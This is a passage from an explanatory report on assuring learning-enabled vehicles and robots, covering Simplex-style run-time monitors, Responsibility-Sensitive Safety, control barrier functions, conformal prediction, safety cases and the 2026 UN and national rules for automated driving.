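Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, so they can retrain the learned controller without repeating that work. If they relied on a proof about the network itself, they would have to redo it after retraining. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, builds on Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need confidence in the main controller even when they use a monitor.

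Researchers have since relaxed the original design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that the backup can be a neural network that has not been proved safe, provided the monitor checks its plans too. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed the monitor's check. In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it stays in control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, let the neural controller take over again and retrained it to behave more safely. They tested this on a ground robot crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

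A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. The F-16 system's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", and only then "prevent collisions". One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. On a road, unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks would brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Uber delayed hard braking by a second because it worried about false alarms, and the delay made the Tempe crash worse.

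### A formula for following distance

For a car, the monitor needs a definition of "safe" that allows for other drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such definitions from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start with one car following another. The smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max))

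- v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the car behind will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond "properly", which means accelerating at no more than a during the response time and then braking at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

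Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The formula gives 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. The table shows how changing only the braking figures affects this distance.

| Braking of the rear car | Braking expected of the front car | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m |
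| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 68 m |

The guarantee depends on these choices. Suppose a developer sets b_min to 8 and the rear car follows at 14 metres, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4. If the front car brakes hard and the rear car accelerates during its response time, as the formula allows, they will collide at a relative speed of about 42 km/h. The last row requires no assumption about the front car's brakes, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the figures, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

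### What RSS promises about blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built the rest of the model on five rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way when someone else takes it. They should also be careful where they cannot see far, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash, provided that it perceives the road correctly and others stay within the assumed limits. It can still be hit, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it. The only way to rule that out is not to drive. If everyone followed the rules there would be no crashes, but human drivers don't always follow them.

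That makes RSS more useful for deciding who was responsible for a crash than for predicting how many people will get hurt. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, and under RSS the driver behind would usually be at fault. Two fleets could follow RSS perfectly and have different injury rates, for example because one braked more smoothly and gave the drivers behind more time to react.

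*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of part of the model, carried out with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving machines. The proof rules out collisions along the direction of the lane, given the model's assumptions. It doesn't show whether b_min is right for a particular car on a particular road.

### Computing where others could lawfully go

A group at the Technical University of Munich replaced fixed distances with a calculation for each scene. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aimed for what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident whatever other people do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out the method in detail:

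1. Calculate every place that each detected road user could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
2. Find the last moment on the car's planned path at which it could still avoid all of those places.
3. Plan an emergency manoeuvre from that moment to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in its lane.
4. If this works, let the car follow the plan up to that moment. If it doesn't, carry out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous round.

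The areas in step 1 grow quickly. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 10 metres after five, an area 25 times as large. Checking the whole planned path would therefore reject many reasonable plans. The Munich method requires only the first part of the path to be safe, because the car will have a new plan before it reaches the rest.

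According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Pek and colleagues tested this in a virtual environment built from urban traffic recorded in Munich, with the software looking three to six seconds ahead. The simulated car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored all other road users.

Pek and Althoff also made 127 test drives in a BMW. In some, they used a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car still stopped in front of a foam dummy vehicle. In other tests it swerved onto the shoulder when a car cut in and braked, and into the next lane when a pedestrian stepped out. There were no collisions. These drives are good evidence that a real car can carry out the emergency manoeuvres. They are weaker evidence about coping with real people, because the car that cut in existed only in the software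 and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movements.

To find out how often the system would interfere, they applied it to recordings of a human driving 17 kilometres through commuter traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, it would have intervened in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). The drives lasted only about 23 minutes, so that is more than four interventions a minute. Many came in clusters, and one car turning into a parking area accounted for seven.

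| Reason for intervening | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Failure of the planning calculation | 14 | No |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were unnecessary. The longest of these would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%, which Pek and Althoff thought passengers would not immediately notice. Engineers can prevent most of the unnecessary interventions by adding the right-of-way rules.

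### Changing an action as little as possible

A monitor that switches suddenly to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and can wear out a machine. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a formula h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, where the robot can only just avoid harm. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain that the robot stays safe if every action satisfies

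ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general version allows other increasing functions of h.) Far from the edge, the margin may shrink quickly. At the edge, h is zero and the margin may not shrink at all.

Consider a car at speed v, a distance D from a wall, with maximum braking b. Its margin is the distance left over after braking as hard as it can:

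h = D − v²/(2b)

If c is the acceleration the controller asks for, the inequality becomes

c ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 50 km/h, with b = 7 and α = 1 per second and no delay before the brakes act, the car may accelerate at up to 1.2 metres per second squared when it is 30 metres from the wall. At 22 metres it must brake at 2.9 or more, and at 13.8 metres, where h is zero, it must brake at the full 7. If the learned controller commands braking at 4 when the car is 22 metres away, the filter does not change the command. If the controller commands constant speed at that distance, the filter changes the command to braking at 2.9, the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality.

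A smaller α makes the filter step in earlier. Halving it would require the same braking of 2.9 at 30 metres instead of 22. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter with a single setting that controls how early it steps in. The inequality also tends to bring a robot back if sensor noise or a model error has pushed it slightly past the edge, but this doesn't help if the robot has already hit someone.

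The formula is easy to find for a car and a wall, but much harder for a robot arm with many joints working among people, because the usual methods for finding safe sets become impractical as the number of variables grows. A filter can also keep a robot safe while stopping it from doing its job. If an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, the smallest correction may be to stop, and the robot may stay there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses when such filters leave a machine stopped in the wrong place, going round in circles or moving ever further from its goal.

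### Detecting unfamiliar situations

All of these checks need accurate information about the surroundings. Some monitors therefore try to detect when a network's input is unlike its training data, which is the switch Abbeel predicted in 2016. A common method is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their outputs differ. Another is to measure how far the network's internal features for a new image are from those for the training images.

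Networks can also agree on a wrong output. The four strongest models in Fail2Drive all failed when a wall blocked the road, so a monitor that relied on disagreement between them might have detected nothing.

Someone also has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that limit from data. Suppose a network predicts where pedestrians will be in one second, and a developer measures its errors on n recorded pedestrians that it was not trained on. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes number

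k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 pedestrians and δ = 0.05, k is 950. If the 950th error is 0.8 metres, the car draws a circle of radius 0.8 metres around each predicted position and stays out of it. The next pedestrian will be inside her circle with a probability of at least 95%, however bad the network is. A worse network just produces larger circles.

This guarantee holds only if the next pedestrian comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, so it fails under distribution shift, when that mix changes. Suppose only 70% of the original errors were below 0.4 metres, and the network's errors double in heavy rain. In that rain, the same circles would contain only 70% of pedestrians, and the calculation would give the car no warning.

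The 95% is also an average over all pedestrians. If 2% of them use wheelchairs, the circles could contain 96% of the others but only 46% of wheelchair users and still be right 95% of the time overall. A developer could calibrate separately for wheelchair users, but would need enough recordings of them. Limiting errors to one in a million also takes a lot of data, because the formula needs at least 999,999 recorded examples.

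Some systems combine the two ideas. *AutoAgent0* (2026) cites a controller, SODA-MPC, that measures disagreement among networks and switches to a reachability-based controller when the disagreement exceeds a limit set by conformal prediction.

### Learned planners with written checks

Companies that use learned planners have adopted parts of this approach. In Mobileye's 2017 design, reinforcement learning could help choose manoeuvres such as overtaking, while RSS limited what the car was allowed to do. Mobileye's current cars may work differently. Waymo's separate check on each path follows the same idea, but it is probably at least partly learned. A learned check can cover situations for which nobody has written a formula, but it lacks the main advantage of Simplex, which is having a component simple enough to verify.

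Badrinarayanan of Wayve objected that written safety logic becomes brittle in situations nobody foresaw. *AutoAgent0* provides some evidence on both sides. It adds checks to existing driving models and tests them on Fail2Drive, the benchmark with pairs of ordinary and changed routes. Fixed rules score each proposed path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and other criteria. A second detector compares camera and lidar data to find objects the driving model missed. If the rules reject every path, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round an obstacle, and the rules check that too. The table shows the results for the SparseDriveV2 model as each part was added.

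| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With independent perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system given perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes because it often could only stop. Adding recovery planning let it complete many more routes, but it had nearly three times as many collisions as with stopping alone. A developer who looked only at the success rate would choose the full system, even though a pedestrian might prefer the version that stops.

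The developers also compared their system with simpler monitors on 160 of the routes. A version of RSS that could only ask for braking reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, and a monitor that slowed the car when the planner was uncertain reduced it to 46.3%. Their own system raised it to 83.8%. They built the simpler monitors themselves and ran each route once, so the exact differences are less reliable than the general pattern. They also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles, so some of the improvement probably came from better perception. The vision-language model takes seconds to respond, so when someone steps off the kerb, the car still depends on the rules and on braking.

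### Missing the same pedestrian

The most serious weakness of a run-time check is that it usually relies on the same perception as the planner. If the detector misses a wheelchair user at dusk, RSS calculates no distance to her, the reachability method draws no area around her, and the barrier function doesn't account for her. The car can then hit her even though the proofs remain valid. Pek and Althoff acknowledge that their method requires the car to detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

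Mobileye's answer in 2017 was to use at least two independent systems to detect each object. Suppose each system makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, and engineers can test each system separately with a realistic amount of data. But if one in 100 of the first system's mistakes also affects the second, joint failures happen about once every 3 million hours, or about 300 times as often. Two cameras with networks trained on the same images could easily share that proportion of mistakes. A camera and a radar share fewer, but most sensors can't detect a child behind a parked van.

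A second detector still halved the remaining collisions in the *AutoAgent0* tests and let the car complete more routes. Perfect perception improved the full system further, which suggests that perception was still limiting its performance.

Checks also enforce only the rules someone has written. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would not have stopped them.

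### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these methods rely on stopping as the last resort. Stopping is reasonable on a quiet street, but it creates a new danger if the car is on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller may fly it in safe circles instead. A two-legged robot may fall on someone if it freezes mid-step.

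Engineers can require the fallback to end somewhere the machine can safely stay. This works only if such a place exists and the map shows it. If a long tunnel has no shoulder, engineers would have to keep the car from entering unless it was certain to get out, or accept that it might have to stop inside. Stopping can also cause harm that a collision check would miss, as when a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance in Austin.

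### When other people break the rules

Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* notes that the Munich guarantee holds only if other people drive legally. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for similarly assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules. Neither method can drop such assumptions entirely, because a car that allowed for someone running a red light at every junction would have to slow down or stop at green lights.

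The Munich software can adjust its prediction once it detects that someone is breaking the rules, but by then the car has less time to react. Some of its assumed limits can also be wrong when nobody is doing anything unusual. In the BMW tests, the software assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, which is a brisk walk. A child running at 4 metres per second from 4 metres away would reach the car's path in one second instead of two, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second. Raising the limit to 4 metres per second would cover the child but also make the car slow down for many people who are only standing on the pavement.

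## Safety cases and approval: how the evidence is combined and judged

Crash records come too late to decide whether a new design should be approved, and simulations and proofs are only as reliable as their assumptions. Engineers therefore combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. New United Nations rules for driverless cars rely on this method, partly because older standards are poorly suited to trained networks.

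### Why older standards fit poorly

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, starts from a hazard such as a failure to brake. Engineers derive written requirements from the hazard, then trace each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can trace a requirement to a hand-written rule, such as one for braking at 21 metres, but no line of code in a trained network corresponds to braking for a wheelchair user at dusk, so that requirement can't be traced to code in the same way.

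Engineers also measure how much of their code the tests have run, because code that never ran may contain a bug. The code for running a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so one photograph can run nearly all of it, and the network may still fail on the next photograph. After retraining, engineers have to check the whole network again.

ISO 26262 also concentrates on faults, but a detector that misses a child because she looks small in the image may have no fault. Three later documents cover more of these problems.

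| Document | Edition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare that hides a pedestrian |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | A safety case for a vehicle without a human driver, with independent assessment and measurements after launch |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Requirements for the data, training, testing and monitoring of AI components in road vehicles |

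None of them sets a pass mark, such as a maximum share of pedestrians a detector may miss. The developer has to propose one and defend it.

### Building one branch of a safety case

Suppose a company claims that its car yields to pedestrians at night. To make the claim testable, the company limits it to lit city streets and speeds up to 50 km/h, and decides to tolerate one failure to yield per million encounters.

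The part of the argument about the pedestrian detector can follow AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns for the argument and a six-stage process for producing the evidence. The table applies the stages to this example, in which the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so the camera network must detect people by the time they are 30 metres away.

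| Stage | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The company has described the detector's job correctly | Hazard analysis, stopping distances | People cross where the design assumed nobody would |
| 2. Requirements | Missing one person in 1,000 at 30 metres is good enough | A calculation from the target for the whole car | The lidar misses the same people as the camera |
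| 3. Data | The images represent these streets at night | Counts by weather, age, clothing and mobility aid | Hardly any images show wheelchair users |
| 4. Training | The network learned to find people, not a misleading cue | Training records, tests with one thing changed | It finds people only on painted crossings |
| 5. Verification | It meets the requirement on new images | Tests by a separate team | Engineers retrain it after the tests |
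| 6. Deployment | It works as well in the car | Track tests with dummies, monitoring on the road | A dirty lens, or more near misses than predicted |

The requirement in stage 2 assumes that lidar finds 999 of every 1,000 people the camera misses, so the car misses one person in a million. If lidar finds only 990, the car will miss ten people in a million, and the company will have to improve a sensor, slow the car down or withdraw the claim.

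In stage 5, the testers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, by the formula used earlier for miles without a death. If only 60 of those encounters involve wheelchair users, the testers can be equally confident only that the detector misses fewer than about 5% of wheelchair users.

The full safety case needs branches for prediction, planning and braking as well as detection, because a car can detect a pedestrian and still fail to yield. Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her.

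*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) illustrates the effort involved by applying AMLAS to the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The process requires 34 separate pieces of safety evidence, even though this system ran only in a simulator and in a very restricted set of conditions. A robotaxi has many learned functions and a far larger operational design domain.

### Waymo's published safety case

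In 2023 Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo published the framework for the company's safety case, whose overall claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The framework distinguishes three kinds of hazard, which come from the car's hardware and software design, from how it drives, and from running the service. A later Waymo paper describes criteria for approving a software release. These include compliance with traffic rules as well as predicted crash risk, so a low predicted crash rate should not be enough on its own.

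Waymo has published the framework and a lot of supporting research, but not the complete case with the evidence for each claim. Outsiders therefore can't look up what the case contained about school buses before the faulty release of August 2025, or which sub-claim turned out to be wrong.

Waymo announced in November 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes. That same autumn, its cars were passing stopped school buses. Such an audit can show that a company has a sound procedure and follows it, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular release is safe.

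### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the work on the safety case had missed the danger and was weakened by a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

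One remedy is to list every reason a claim might be false and cross each one off only when there is evidence against it. The last column of the table above is a start on such a list. A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues gives this approach some support. They gave students mixed evidence about the death penalty. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but asking them to consider how they would have judged each study had it found the opposite reduced their bias. Engineers with a launch date are in a very different situation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

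UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor. Independence probably helps most when the assessor has real doubts. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced better ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An assessor whom the company chooses and pays may be closer to a devil's advocate.

Some researchers want to calculate a numerical level of confidence in the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen such methods in 2017 and found cases where the methods gave implausible answers. There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies prevents accidents.

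Monitoring after launch depends less on anyone's judgement. If a fleet has 100,000 night-time encounters a day, the claim above implies about one failure to yield every ten days. If the claim were true, five or more failures in ten days would happen by chance less than once in 250 such periods, so the company would have good reason to reject it. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not record that it failed to yield to her, so the company needs another source of evidence, such as a separate sensor or complaints from the public.

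### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving systems. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can base their own laws on. The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect within about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

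Both texts centre on the safety case. A manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, fit a data recorder, and report safety problems after launch. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, points out that the draft contains no numerical performance requirements. Its requirements are general, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

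An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers can decide how to show this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft guidance, they should explain how they apply this standard, and no approach counts as better than another. One company could use a computer model of an attentive driver's reactions and another could use a driving examiner's judgement, so the same car might pass one test and fail the other.

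End-to-end systems pose a further difficulty because they may have no separate pedestrian detector for the branch above to cover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these systems are on the agenda of the UN's follow-up group, which meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

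### National rules in December 2026

| Place | What happens before driverless use | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves each vehicle type | Rules in force since 2022, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year for most uses |
| Great Britain | Type approval, then authorisation to drive without a human | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules unfinished |
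| China | A mandatory national standard will apply | Drafting finished and approval under way in June 2026 |
| United States, federal | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No standard for driving competence yet; recall powers in force |
| United States, states | Varies | California requires permits and updated its rules in April 2026 |

The EU is starting to lift its limit with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires such a car to avoid every collision with anyone or anything that crosses or blocks its path. Testers check this by putting the "smallest relevant object" in the car's way, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a system that can't detect a crawling toddler could be tested with a larger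 dummy. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for extra scenarios, so it could close this gap, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

Britain's draft safety principles require self-driving vehicles to match careful and competent drivers, a higher standard than matching the average driver. Comparisons with people should use sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable locations. Waymo's American benchmark would not qualify because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. The UK Government reported that 56% of respondents to an earlier consultation supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39% opposed it.

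The government plans to judge cars largely by their behaviour, and two of its agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. A driving test works for people because someone who stops for pedestrians on the test route will almost certainly stop for them elsewhere. In Fail2Drive, learned driving systems failed after small changes to a familiar scene, which is a reason not to assume the same of a network. Examiners would need to vary the scenes and keep some secret.

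Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's standard will build on the UN text and add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 automation. At Level 3, a person must take over when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the car needs no human within its operational design domain. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) reports that the standard will also include standardised test scenarios.

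A safety-case rule is harder to write in the United States because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. NHTSA has started work on standards for driving competence that would meet this requirement. Fixed tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, but a developer can train a network on published tests until it passes them, as already happens with research benchmarks.

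For now, federal policy relies on recalls and on exemptions from older design rules. In July NHTSA allowed Zoox to operate 2,500 of its purpose-built robotaxis for two years under closer supervision. The SELF DRIVE Act, which would create a national framework, has stalled, and the Eno Center for Transportation considers it unlikely to pass in this Congress (*Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). A separate House transport bill would require manufacturers of driverless trucks to produce a safety case. According to Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, the government's September strategy creates no new obligations. The strategy leaves licensing and traffic law to the states, but notes that a traffic violation may also be evidence of a safety defect.

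### Approval beforehand or recall afterwards

Approval can stop a dangerous design before it hurts anyone, and American safety groups generally want stricter testing before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But an authority approves a particular version of the software, and developers may replace it within two months. A routine update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so a single approval a year earlier would have missed it.

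Reviewing every update would delay those that fix faults as well as those that introduce them. Waymo finished installing its fix across the whole fleet 18 days after deciding to release it. A four-week review would have more than doubled that time, although an authority could let urgent fixes through and review them afterwards.

Recalls apply to the software actually on the road, but only after someone has noticed a problem. In the United States, noticing problems depends heavily on companies' own crash reports, which IIHS found were redacted too much.

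Limiting fleet size reduces the harm a fault does before it is fixed. Suppose a fault seriously injures one person every 10 million miles and takes nine weeks to find and fix. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, like Waymo's, would injure 3.6 people on average in that time. A fleet of 1,500 cars with the same weekly mileage per car would injure 1.2. But a limit also slows the spread of a safe design, and the smaller fleet would take three times as long to drive the miles needed to show that the design is safe.

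The UN and British rules combine approval with later monitoring and enforcement. This suits learned software better than either method alone, provided the authority has enough staff who can challenge a safety case.

### Aircraft and humanoid robots

Aviation regulators are moving more cautiously. Guidance published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2024 covers learned software that assists a person or works alongside one, but not software that acts without human oversight. It would therefore not cover a driverless robotaxi. Under the guidance, engineers trace requirements through the training data and tests instead of through lines of code, and the network must stop learning before it enters service.

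Cutting the power makes an ordinary factory arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, so even this basic safety measure needs rethinking for humanoids. In 2025, ISO experts began drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. Until such a standard exists, developers of a humanoid have to define a safe stop themselves and justify that definition in the safety case.

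### Safer on average, or acceptable to everyone?

A safety case also needs a definition of "acceptably safe", and people disagree about it. One view is that a fleet should operate as soon as it hurts fewer people than human drivers do. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND supported this in 2017 with a model of future road deaths. In most of their scenarios, introducing cars 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect cars. The result depends on the cars improving with use and on the public accepting them despite their crashes.

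Koopman thinks self-driving cars must be safer than human drivers on average, but that this is not enough. In 2024 he and William Widen, a law professor, argued that a definition of safety for these vehicles must also include legal and ethical limits. Koopman thinks a company should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or let its cars keep driving in a way that would count as negligent if a human driver did it.

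Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 10 of them cyclists, and robotaxis would kill 60, 15 of them cyclists. The robotaxis would pass a test based on the average, although they would kill 50% more cyclists. They would fail Koopman's test, and would probably breach the British principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

Repeated law-breaking is harder to judge because it may not injure anyone. Austin's school district wanted Waymo off the streets during school travel times. If Waymo's 200 or so cars there each drove 1,000 miles a week, with a third of those miles in school travel times, replacing them with human drivers during those times would cause about one extra injury crash every five weeks, based on Waymo's overall crash rates. In the same five weeks, the cars would illegally pass about seven or eight school buses. Very few illegal passes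 injure a child, so an argument from averages favours keeping the cars running, unless one gives a child's death far more weight than a typical injury.

But the company could have kept the cars away from bus stops at the published times, as Koopman suggested. That would have removed much of the risk to children and given up far fewer miles of driving than a suspension. His criteria are most persuasive in cases like this, where a company knows about a specific danger and can avoid it with little disruption, and less persuasive as a reason to hold back a whole fleet that is already preventing injuries.

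European governments face a similar question about Tesla's supervised system, which can exceed speed limits. Sweden's transport authority has urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla removes that ability, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026). EU countries may vote on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026). Drivers often speed too, and a car that matches the surrounding traffic may be involved in fewer rear-end crashes, but the extra speed makes a large difference to a pedestrian. With the reaction time and braking used throughout this report, a car at 50 km/h can just stop for someone 21 metres ahead, while a car at 60 km/h would hit them at about 37 km/h.
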